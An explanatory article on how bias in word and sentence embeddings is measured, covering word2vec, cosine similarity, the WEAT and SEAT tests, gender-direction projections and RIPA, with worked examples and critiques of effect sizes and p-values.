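# Measuring moral and social bias in word and sentence embeddings with constructed sentences

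## What embeddings are and what a bias score is meant to show

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a computer model assigns to a word or sentence. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors, so search engines and chatbots can use embeddings to find texts that are close in meaning. Because the models learn from text that people wrote, the vectors partly reflect what those people associated with women, old age, insects or theft. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to measure these associations. They compare the vectors of chosen words, or of short sentences written for the test, and compute a score, which they read as a sign of social bias or as a moral judgement. How far that reading is justified depends first on where the numbers come from.

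### Vectors from neighbouring words

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of *ongchoi* in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard often appear in similar sentences.

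A computer can do a crude version of this by counting. In a Wikipedia corpus, *cherry* appears near *pie* 442 times and near *computer* twice, while *information* appears near *pie* 5 times and near *computer* 3,325 times. Each word's counts already form a vector, but an unwieldy one with tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero.

Word2vec, a program from 2013, gets much shorter vectors (typically 50 to 1,000 numbers) by guessing instead of counting. It starts by giving every word a random vector. Then it reads through text, say the phrase "a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch". It takes *apricot* and treats the two words on either side as true neighbours. For each true neighbour it also draws a few words at random, such as *aardvark*, to serve as false ones. The program estimates the probability that a candidate word c is a real neighbour of the word w from the dot product of their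 vectors, which is what comes out when one multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

P(c is a neighbour of w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

A large dot product gives a probability near 1. After each guess, the program shifts the vectors slightly to raise the dot product of *apricot* with *jam* and lower that of *apricot* with *aardvark*. After enough text, *apricot* and *peach* lie close together, even if they rarely appear side by side, because both have moved towards *jam*.

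Nobody labels anything during training. This matters most for words with little meaning of their own, such as first names. *Courtney* has virtually no definition, so its vector can come only from the sentences in which people used it.

To compare two vectors, researchers nearly always use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (4, −3). Each has length 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. The dot product of a and b is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and the two arrows point almost the same way. The dot product of a and c is 12 − 12 = 0, so those two stand at a right angle. The scale runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Stretching a to (30, 40) changes none of these results. That is the point of dividing by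 the lengths, because frequent words tend to have longer count vectors and would otherwise look similar to everything. From the real Wikipedia counts for *pie*, *data* and *computer*, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between *digital* and *information* and 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*.

### From words to sentences

Word2vec and GloVe, a similar program that the first bias tests relied on, are static, meaning that each word has one fixed vector. *Mouse* therefore has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the device. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, instead compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, using the rest of the sentence.

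Contextual models can give the same word very different vectors in different sentences. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of words that recur across sentences, such as *dog* in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in another sentence about a dog and some bacon. In all three models tested (BERT, ELMo and GPT-2), a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation among a word's vectors on average. The vectors for words like *the* and *of* varied among the most. Since these words hardly have several meanings, the variation seems to come more from the variety of contexts than from ambiguity. All three models are old and small by now, but current language models also compute each word's vector from its context. This complicates bias tests, because the vector for a name in a test sentence depends partly on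 the rest of the sentence.

A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into one vector. Its network produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the encoder then pools these into one. Mean pooling averages them, and max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension. A third option keeps only one token's vector. In BERT this token is a special marker at the start, while models built like GPT use the last token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that, in GPT-like models, only the last token's vector draws on the entire text.

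Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a three-word sentence has the word vectors (1, 0), (5, 2) and (0, 1). Mean pooling gives (2, 1), max pooling gives (5, 2), and keeping the last token gives (0, 1). The mean and max results happen to be close, with a cosine of 0.997, but the last token's vector has a cosine of only 0.45 with the mean. A bias score therefore depends on the pooling method. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single word as sentences get longer. Leaving context effects aside, swapping one word in a three-word sentence moves the average by a third of the difference between the two words, and in a thirty-word sentence by a thirtieth. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018) describes two early encoders from Google, one of which adds up the word vectors and divides by the square root of the sentence's length. That division doesn't affect cosine similarity, because it changes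 only the vector's length.

Pooling alone does not give good sentence vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared the cosines between sentence vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences are. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.8 and the vector for BERT's start marker scored 29.2, both worse than averaged vectors from GloVe, an older static model, at 61.3. Training BERT further on pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other or contradicts it, raised the score to about 75. At least one early bias test on BERT used vectors without this further training, so a null result there may reflect a poor measure of meaning rather than an absence of bias.

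The paper also reported a speedup that explains why industry adopted the method. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT had to process every pair together, but about 5 seconds with one stored vector per sentence.

### Where the vectors are at work in 2026

Embeddings remain in use alongside large language models. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten large language models on 37 tasks. The best language model scored 77.6 and the best embedding model 77.2, a difference within statistical noise. Running the benchmark cost $154 with that language model and 11 cents with that embedding model. The language models did better at retrieval that requires reasoning. Systems therefore commonly combine the two: an embedding model is used to find the passages closest to a user's question, and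 a language model writes the answer from them.

Job matching works similarly. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for job search and people search in which embeddings pick out candidate results and a small language model reorders the top 250. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes the same basic method for the site's feed. The system pools a language model's internal vectors into one vector for the member and one for the item, then compares the two by cosine.

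Yadav's (2026) audit of embedding models for hiring, *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, argues that bias in the vectors enters every ranking built on them, before any other rule applies. That seems right, since a profile that misses LinkedIn's top 250 never reaches the second model. But this bias does not determine the outcome by itself. The pipeline in *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) combines embeddings with keyword search and business-rule filters, each of which could increase or outweigh a bias in the vectors.

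### A test borrowed from psychology

The first test for bias in embeddings copied the design of the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998 to measure associations that people may not report when asked. The test times people as they sort words using two buttons. In the first round, participants press one button for flowers (*daisy*, *iris*) and pleasant words (*love*, *laughter*), and the other for insects (*flea*, *spider*) and unpleasant words (*abuse*, *hatred*). In the second round, flowers and insects swap buttons, and most people are slower. The difference in speed measures how much more readily they associate flowers than insects with pleasantness.

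Psychologists report the gap as an effect size, the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. Greenwald's test with flowers and insects, which had 32 participants, gave an effect size of 1.35. When names replaced the flowers and insects in the same procedure, Americans connected African American names with unpleasant words more readily than they did European American names.

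*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, a 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test. The test uses word lists from psychologists' studies of people, but it measures cosine similarity because embeddings have no reaction times. For flowers and insects in GloVe, the effect size was 1.50. This does not mean that GloVe is more biased than people are. The "subjects" in the embedding test are words, so the standard deviation measures the spread among words rather than participants, and the paper warns against comparing its effect sizes with those from human studies.

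Because the design was borrowed, every word list already had a human result to check against. But the design yields only a comparison, so the same score could arise because flowers lie close to pleasant words or because insects lie close to unpleasant ones.

### Three things called bias

Flowers and insects are a harmless case, which is why Greenwald's group chose them, but researchers still call their associations a bias in the technical sense. In machine learning, "bias" can mean any prior information a system brings to a new case, and no system could learn without some. Some of this information is accurate. Caliskan and colleagues found that the association of 50 occupation words with female terms in GloVe correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States.

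Bias can also have the narrower meaning of stereotype. Caliskan and colleagues use "stereotyped" for regularities that come from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define a stereotype more strictly, as a negative and fixed generalisation about a labelled social group. A link between women's names and family words fits the first definition but may not fit the second, because it is not obviously negative. Researchers choose between the definitions by judgement when they choose the word lists.

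Different models can also have similar scores for a harmless association but very different scores for a stereotype. *Universal Sentence Encoder* reports an effect size of 1.38 for its encoder on flowers and insects, close to GloVe's 1.50. For men's and women's names with career and family words, the effect size was 1.81 for GloVe and 0.02 for the newer encoder.

The third meaning is a harmful difference in treatment. Caliskan and colleagues describe the classic evidence, a field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) describes a similar case in software, a recruitment model that Amazon abandoned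 because it marked down résumés containing terms associated with women. Jurafsky and Martin call this allocational harm, where a group loses jobs or credit, and distinguish it from representational harm, where a system demeans or ignores a group, whether or not anyone loses such resources.

An association score gives direct evidence about the first meaning of bias. It gives evidence about the second only after someone has argued that the chosen words express a stereotype. Evidence about treatment requires observing what a system does with its vectors.

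A moral score is a number that researchers compute from embeddings and read as how acceptable an action is. It describes what the training texts associate with the action, and cannot show whether the action is right or wrong. For example, Jurafsky and Martin report that in vectors trained on text from the 1930s, the closeness of Chinese surnames to adjectives such as *industrious* and *superstitious* matches the stereotypes that Americans voiced in a 1933 survey. The vectors accurately reflect a prejudice, but this is not evidence that the prejudice is true. A moral score computed from the same texts would likewise reflect what their writers approved and disapproved of. It might also reflect something other than morality, such as valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. People rate *heartbreak* at 2.5 for valence and *music* at 7.7, although heartbreak is not immoral.

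### Why researchers write their own sentences

To test whether a sentence encoder associates engineering more closely with men than with women, a researcher can compare its vectors for constructed sentences such as "Greg is an engineer" and "Emily is an engineer". Two sentences that differ only in the word under test form a minimal pair, and any difference between their vectors must originate with that word. Newspaper sentences don't allow this inference, because the ones about female engineers may also be more recent, longer, or more often about prizes, and any of these differences could affect the vectors. A template, which is a fixed sentence with a slot for the word, can produce hundreds of minimal pairs.

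The control is only partial, because two names can differ in how common they are as well as in the gender they suggest. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names from their lists because the names were too rare in the corpus.

Constructed sentences are also less realistic, since people rarely write "Emily is an engineer" on its own. Yadav rejected both word lists and templated sentences for the hiring audit as poor stand-ins for résumés and job postings, and relied in part on 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions. But real biographies lack the control that constructed sentences provide, because men's and women's biographies within one profession can differ in much besides gender.

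*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) changes a signal such as gender, age or place of residence in a whole résumé, then compares the altered version with the original in a matching system based on cosine similarity. The text is about as long as what an employer would receive. But one altered line is a small part of a long document, so under mean pooling it may barely change the vector.

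## Scoring word lists against each other

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, needs only four lists of words and a model's finished vectors. Researchers still use it nine years after Caliskan and colleagues published it. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, describe versions for sentences, images, speech and generated video, and *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies the test to job postings in two current embedding models. The later versions build on the same arithmetic, which has odd properties that are easiest to see in the original test.

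### From cosines to an effect size

The two target sets, X and Y, hold the words under study, such as eight men's names and eight women's names. The two attribute sets, A and B, define the scale, such as eight career words and eight family words. The calculation starts with a single target word w. Its association is its average cosine similarity to the words in A minus its average cosine similarity to the words in B:

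s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, give an example in which *he* has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the two words in list A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the two in list B. Its association is the difference between the two averages, 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. A positive number means the word lies closer to A. The test averages over lists because many words have several meanings, which makes any single comparison noisy.

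The test statistic adds up the associations in X and subtracts those in Y:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

A permutation test then checks whether the gap could be an accident of which words fell into which list. It pools all the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split (Xᵢ, Yᵢ). The p-value is the share of splits that beat the real one:

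p = Pr[S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)]

Caliskan and colleagues write of shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the targets, as here.

The effect size is the number that most papers quote:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

### Four words, worked through

Suppose the two words in X have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the two in Y have −0.02 and −0.06. The means are 0.08 and −0.04, which differ by 0.12. The four numbers have a standard deviation of 0.063, so the effect size is 0.12/0.063 = 1.90. This standard deviation uses the population formula, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of words. The sample formula divides by one less, which raises the standard deviation to 0.073 and lowers the effect size to 1.64.

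Either figure is far above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. But four words can be split into two lists of two in only six ways, which give test statistics of 0.24, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.24. The real split gives 0.24 and no other split gives more, so the strict "greater than" in the formula yields p = 0, which cannot be right. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the observed split must be counted too. The p-value is then 1/6, or 0.17, and no set of associations could make it smaller. Three words per list give 20 splits and a minimum p-value of exactly 0.05. Eight words per list give 12,870 splits, which is enough for much smaller p-values.

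Dividing all four associations by 100 reduces the difference in means to 0.0012 and the standard deviation to 0.00063, but the effect size is still 1.90. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate, and a researcher who reports only the effect size leaves out how far apart they are. In the example from Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, the associations run from −0.6 to 0.5, a range nearly seven times as wide as in the first illustration, and the effect size is again about 1.9.

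Both results are close to 2 because, with equal lists and the population formula, the effect size cannot go any higher. When the lists are equally long, one list's mean lies some distance δ above the overall mean and the other's lies δ below it, so the top of the fraction is 2δ. The variance of all the associations is δ² plus v, the average variance within the two lists. Hence

d = 2δ / √(δ² + v)

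This reaches 2 only when v is zero, meaning that all the words within a list have the same association. In the illustration, δ is 0.06 and v is 0.0004, which gives 1.90 again. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) give a longer proof of the same limit in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*. The sample formula lowers the limit to 1.73 for four target words and 1.94 for sixteen. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample formula, Schröder and colleagues use the population formula, and the original paper does not specify which it uses.

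The ceiling also makes the 0.8 threshold a poor guide, because that threshold comes from Cohen's d, which normally divides by the spread within groups and has no upper limit.

### What the original lists showed

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on GloVe vectors built from 840 billion tokens of web text. They repeated the tests on word2vec vectors built from about 100 billion tokens of Google News. The table gives their effect sizes beside those from the human studies from which the word lists came.

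| Target sets | Attribute sets | Words per target set | Words per attribute set | People | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
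| The same, with names from the résumé experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | 25 | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same, with names from the résumé experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant (short lists) | 16 | 8 | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
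| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 7 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The set sizes are those for GloVe; the word2vec run used 18 names per set from the résumé experiment. All ten GloVe results had p-values below 0.02. With word2vec, nine of the ten were significant; the exception was the association of young people's names with pleasantness, which disappeared. The paper attributes the weaker replication to rare words, especially names, whose vectors are noisier in the smaller corpus. That is plausible, but it also means a score describes one set of vectors and may not hold for another.

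The "subjects" in WEAT are words, so the "People" column is not comparable with the others. An embedding combines the writing of a vast number of people into one set of vectors, from which nobody can tell how much those people varied. Bryson, who co-created WEAT, compares running it on an embedding to giving the Implicit Association Test to a set of people.

The career and family row shows how misleading the comparison would be. Its human effect, measured on about 39,000 participants, is the smallest in the human column, while its GloVe effect, measured on 16 names, is the largest in the GloVe column. We can't conclude from this whether GloVe is more sexist than the participants. Under the population formula, d²/4 is the share of the variation in the associations that list membership accounts for, so an effect of 1.81 means that whether a name is on the male or female list accounts for about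 82% of the variation. For flowers and insects, the share is 56%.

### Uncertainty that the permutation test leaves out

Reshuffling the target words tests how much the effect size depends on their grouping, but it treats every vector as exact, even though the position of a name that occurs a few hundred times is much less certain than that of *she*. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) calculates a margin of error for each GloVe vector from the amount of data behind it, and includes these margins in the uncertainty of the effect size. In American texts from 1900 to 1999, the test of male and female names with career and family words gave a larger effect than the tests with maths and arts words or science and arts words. The difference from maths and arts was clear (p < 0.001), but the difference from science and arts was not (p = 0.11),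 which a ranking by effect size alone would have hidden.

Another check is to retrain the model and see whether the scores stay similar. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) found that most words' gender scores had acceptable test-retest reliability, above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Infrequent words fell short of this more often.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to the averaging. Each association is a mean of many cosines, and WEAT then computes a standard deviation of those means, which is smaller than the spread of the raw cosines. They simulated two groups of eight words with no underlying difference and picked out a draw with an effect size of 1.27. In the raw numbers, the two groups' average distances to the words in A differed by somewhere between 0.005 and 0.061. The example shows that a small difference in distance can produce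 a large effect size, but it isn't evidence that chance often produces such scores, because they chose the draw for being unusual. They recommend plotting the raw cosines and adding control words. When they did this for *priest*, the nearest attributes were ordinary human ones that belonged to no stereotype on the list.

### Checking occupations against the labour market

WEAT has no external yardstick beyond the direction of the human result. For that, Caliskan and colleagues devised a variant called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, or WEFAT. It gives each target word its own score and compares the scores with a known fact about the world. The association is the same as before, except that the formula divides it by the spread of that word's cosines with all the attribute words:

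s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B

WEFAT scored 50 occupation words by how much more strongly each was associated with eight female terms than with eight male terms. The 0.90 correlation is between these scores and women's share of those jobs in 2015 labour figures. In a second test, on 50 names used by both men and women, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of people with each name who were women.

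These correlations are much stronger evidence than a WEAT score that the vectors hold real information about gender, because the percentages come from outside the text. Before the comparison, job titles were reduced to single words (*chemical engineer* became *engineer*), and those that could not be shortened were left out. The fifth of the names whose vectors looked least like names were also discarded, since a word such as *Will* has other uses. Like the effect size, a correlation does not depend on scale, so it shows that GloVe puts the occupations in nearly the right order, but not whether GloVe exaggerates the gaps between them.

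### Projecting words on a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, took a more geometric approach. Subtracting the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* cancels most of what the two words share, so the result should point from male to female. Projecting a word onto this line means taking the dot product of its vector with a vector of length 1 along the line, which gives one number per word.

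Projecting occupation words onto the line between *she* and *he* in word2vec vectors from Google News placed *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* furthest towards *she*, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* furthest towards *he*. Ten American crowd workers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and the projections correlated with their ratings at 0.51. This is moderate agreement, weaker than the 0.81 correlation between the projections from word2vec and those from GloVe.

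A single pair is a shaky basis for a direction, because *man* can also be an exclamation or a verb. The authors therefore took ten pairs, including *woman* and *man*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*, and computed the difference vector of each. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the line along which a set of vectors varies most, then gave one gender direction g, which accounted for most of the variation among the ten. They defined the direct bias of a set N of words that ought to be neutral as

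DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over N

where c sets the strictness. With c = 1, it was 0.08 for 327 occupations, which the paper reads as a substantial gender component in many of them. For comparison, vectors pointing in random directions in a space of 300 dimensions would average about 0.05.

The gender direction looks like a rival to WEAT, but the two are closely related. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1, and an average of dot products equals the dot product with the average. So, as Schröder and colleagues point out, a word's association is

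s(w, A, B) = (w/|w|) · (ā − b̄)

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the scaled vectors in A and B. WEAT, too, projects each word on a line, the one that runs from the average of B to the average of A.

Direct bias takes absolute values, so a word that leans female and one that leans male both add to the total, whereas in WEAT they cancel. If X and Y each contain one word at 0.2 and one at −0.2, the effect size is zero even though all four words are biased. A WEAT score near zero therefore means only that the two lists do not differ on average.

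Measuring bias along any single line also misses some of the pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues found *receptionist* much closer to *softball* than to *football*, although none of these words is gendered by definition, and calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to *softball*. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report a related objection, that two words can be equally far from *he* and *she* while one is near *scientific* and the other is near *caring*.

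### Can the choice of words decide the result?

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, partly because of how it handles vector length. If a neutral word appears as readily near *x* as near *y*, its dot products with the two are equal in an idealised word2vec model. But cosine similarity divides by the lengths of *x* and *y*, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so the two cosines differ unless *x* and *y* are equally common. Pairs such as *man* and *woman* roughly meet this condition, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not.

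The proof shows that WEAT can indicate an association where the corpus has none, but "systematically overestimates" seems too strong. Because WEAT compares two target sets, the distortion largely cancels when both are about equally close to the attribute words overall. Otherwise, it could hide a real association as easily as create a false one.

Their other argument uses lists of one word each. The population standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so the effect size is 2 or −2 whatever the words. *Dog* and *cat*, measured against *womanly* and *manly*, have an effect size of 2.0 with a test statistic of 0.001. The choice of attributes can also reverse the finding. *Door* scores as more male than *curtain* when the attributes are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they are *woman* and *man*, with an effect size of 2.0 in each case.

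The paper calls both results highly significant, with p-values of 0.0, but the zeros again result from the strict "greater than". Two words allow only two splits, so by the rule of Phipson and Smyth the p-value cannot be below 0.5. The ten original tests all had at least six words per list, and the one-word cases do not overturn them. The reversal is harder to dismiss, because either pair of attributes would look like a reasonable definition of gender to someone drawing up a list.

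As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It starts from ordered word pairs and takes the first principal component of their differences, much as the gender direction does, as a vector b of length 1. The score of a word is then simply

RIPA(w) = w · b

Leaving out the division by the length of *w*'s vector lets researchers separate the bias in the text from what training adds. For a single pair, *x* and *y*, and an idealised word2vec model, the score is then proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely *w* is to appear near *x* than near *y*, a ratio that researchers can estimate from the corpus itself.

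One study compared gender associations in word2vec vectors with those in the Wikipedia text used to train them. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the association barely changed, from 0.125 in the corpus to 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. *Nurse* went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female, but *doctor* leaned slightly female in the corpus and less so in the vectors. The amplification probably occurs because training draws together words with similar neighbours, such as *apricot* and *peach*. The corpus figures depend on estimated constants, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its exact size.

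RIPA has no significance test, since the vectors alone are not enough to tell how much data stands behind an association. Its interpretation also holds only for models like word2vec and GloVe. And it still depends on the chosen pairs. The paper argues that *king* and *queen* would serve about as well as *man* and *woman*, as long as the differences between the pairs point roughly the same way. They often do not in BERT, where Schröder and colleagues computed a gender direction from 25 pairs and found that it mostly reflected two of them, which differed a lot from all the others. Leaving those two out gave a direction that represented the remaining 23 better.

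## Putting words into sentence templates

WEAT's formulas need only one vector per item, and a sentence encoder can produce one for a whole sentence, so May, Wang and colleagues (2019) built the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. SEAT replaces each word in a WEAT list with several short sentences that contain it, then runs the same formulas on the sentence vectors. *Adam* becomes "This is Adam.", "Here is Adam.", "Adam is a person." and five more. *Caress*, from the list of pleasant words, becomes fourteen sentences, including "It is a caress." and "Caresses are things."

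May and colleagues call these templates semantically bleached. The templates use words like *this* and *there*, which mean little outside a particular situation, so the sentence's vector should mostly reflect the inserted word. An unbleached template includes content related to the bias being tested, as in "Katie is an engineer with superior technical skills."

### Two new tests and seven encoders

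Besides the ten tests from Caliskan and colleagues, the paper introduced two that suit sentences better than single words. One tests for an American stereotype of Black women as loud, angry and imposing. It compares 15 first names typical of white women with 15 typical of Black women. The attribute sets are 18 adjectives from the stereotype, such as *shrill* and *hostile*, and 18 opposites, such as *calm* and *submissive*, which the first author picked with the help of an online thesaurus.

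The other concerns a double bind that professional women face. In a 2004 experiment by Madeline Heilman and colleagues, people saw women who had clearly succeeded in a typically male job as less likable and more hostile than similar men. When the success was ambiguous, they saw the women as less competent. For clear success, SEAT compares sentences like "Lisa is an engineer with superior technical skills" with "The engineer is agreeable" and "The engineer is abrasive." For ambiguous success, it uses "Lisa is an engineer" with adjectives such as *competent* and *incompetent*. Two control versions use the same names and adjectives on their own or in bleached sentences, to check whether an association depends on the engineering context.

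The seven encoders range from a plain average of GloVe vectors to BERT. They also pool differently: InferSent takes the largest value in each dimension, ELMo averages, GPT uses the last token and BERT uses its start marker. The table gives the effect sizes for sentences. A dagger (†) marks results significant at the 0.01 level, and a double dagger (‡) marks those that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

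| Test | Template | BERT | GPT | ELMo | Universal Sentence Encoder | GenSen | InferSent | GloVe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects: pleasantness | Bleached | 0.62‡ | 0.81‡ | 0.42‡ | 1.38‡ | 1.22‡ | 1.65‡ | 1.56‡ |
| European American, African American names: pleasantness | Bleached | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.38 | 0.32† | 0.97‡ | 1.07‡ | 0.52‡ |
| Male, female names: career | Bleached | 0.08 | 0.35 | −0.38 | 0.83‡ | 1.63‡ | 1.69‡ | 1.74‡ |
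| Angry Black woman stereotype | Bleached | −0.17 | −0.07 | 0.52† | −0.19 | 1.05‡ | 0.98‡ | 0.62‡ |
| Double bind: competent | Bleached | 0.39 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.83‡ | 0.57† | 0.79‡ |
| Double bind: competent | Engineer | 1.17† | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.42† | 0.84 |
| Double bind: likable | Bleached | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.45 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.69† |
| Double bind: likable | Engineer | 0.99 | −0.87 | −0.90 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.33† | 0.51 |

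ELMo, GPT and BERT show less bias on the test than the older encoders, but the test also has trouble detecting that they associate flowers with pleasantness. When it used bare words instead of sentences, the effect sizes for flowers and insects were −0.03, 0.20 and 0.22, none of them significant. If the test can miss such a familiar association, its failure to detect racial or gender bias is weak evidence that the models lack it. For BERT, a likely cause is the use of the start marker's vector, which is a poor measure of a sentence's meaning.

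The result for the angry Black woman stereotype has another explanation. Most of the stereotype adjectives are unpleasant and many of their opposites are pleasant, so the test partly repeats the test of names and pleasantness above it. The same three encoders show the clearest effects in both tests. ELMo is an exception, with a positive effect for the stereotype and a negative one for pleasantness. To separate the stereotype from general unpleasantness, a researcher would need a control list of unpleasant adjectives outside the stereotype, such as *lazy* or *dull*.

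### More sentences, smaller p-values

SEAT tends to produce more significant results than WEAT but smaller effect sizes. On the competence test, the GloVe average has an effect size of 1.62 for bare words, which is not significant at the corrected threshold, and 0.79 for bleached sentences, which is. The templates lower the effect size by adding variation within each target set. They also increase the number of items, so eight names in eight templates give 64 sentences. The permutation test shuffles these sentences as if they were unrelated, although "This is Adam." and "That is Adam." are nearly identical. Shuffling whole names would avoid this problem but reduce the test to eight items per set again.

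Set size probably also explains one of the paper's conclusions. After the correction, May and colleagues found evidence of the double bind only in the bleached competence tests, and inferred that the encoders associate women with incompetence regardless of context. But the engineer versions have only eight sentences per set, so they had little chance of passing, however strong the association. With 12,870 possible splits, the p-value cannot fall below 0.00008. None of the tests in their main results with eight items per set passes the corrected threshold, not even one with an effect size of 1.84, close to the ceiling of 1.94.

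The paper's supplement also settles two details of the original WEAT. According to the replication files, Caliskan and colleagues used the sample formula for the standard deviation and took p-values from a normal curve fitted to 100,000 random splits. SEAT instead counts the splits that score at least as high as the real one, so its p-values are never zero.

### Tests that should agree and don't

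Two of the original tests measure nearly the same thing. One compares maths with arts and the other science with arts, both against male and female terms, with sets of the same size. For the GloVe average, the two p-values are similar, at 0.016 and 0.01 for words and 0.00001 each for sentences. For BERT's sentence vectors, they are 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. GPT shows the opposite pattern, with 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science, and so does GenSen, with 0.12 and 0.001. It is hard to think of a stereotype that would cover maths but not science in one model and the reverse in another.

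ELMo's results are stranger on three tests that compare how strongly European American and African American names are associated with pleasantness. The sets shrink from one test to the next. Larger sets should make a real association easier to detect, so the p-values should rise as the sets shrink. They do for the GloVe average, but for ELMo's sentence vectors they fall from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001.

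The test is one-sided, so a p-value near 1 means the association runs the other way, with African American names closer to the pleasant sentences. The second and third tests use names from the same résumé experiment and differ mainly in their lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Replacing one reasonable list with another was apparently enough to reverse the result.

May and colleagues conclude that the sentences in a set may not form a coherent concept for the encoder. "This is love." and "This is a caress." are both pleasant to a human reader, but ELMo may give them vectors with little in common. They suggest this may be because the templates carry more meaning than intended, or because cosine similarity is a poor measure of likeness for these encoders. They warn that SEAT can detect bias but cannot rule it out, and that any bias it detects may not extend to other words and sentences.

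In ELMo, one list of attributes would have led a researcher to report bias against African American names, and another to report the opposite. A significant SEAT result is therefore evidence about the sentences in the test, and counts as evidence about a group only if tests with several lists and templates give similar results.

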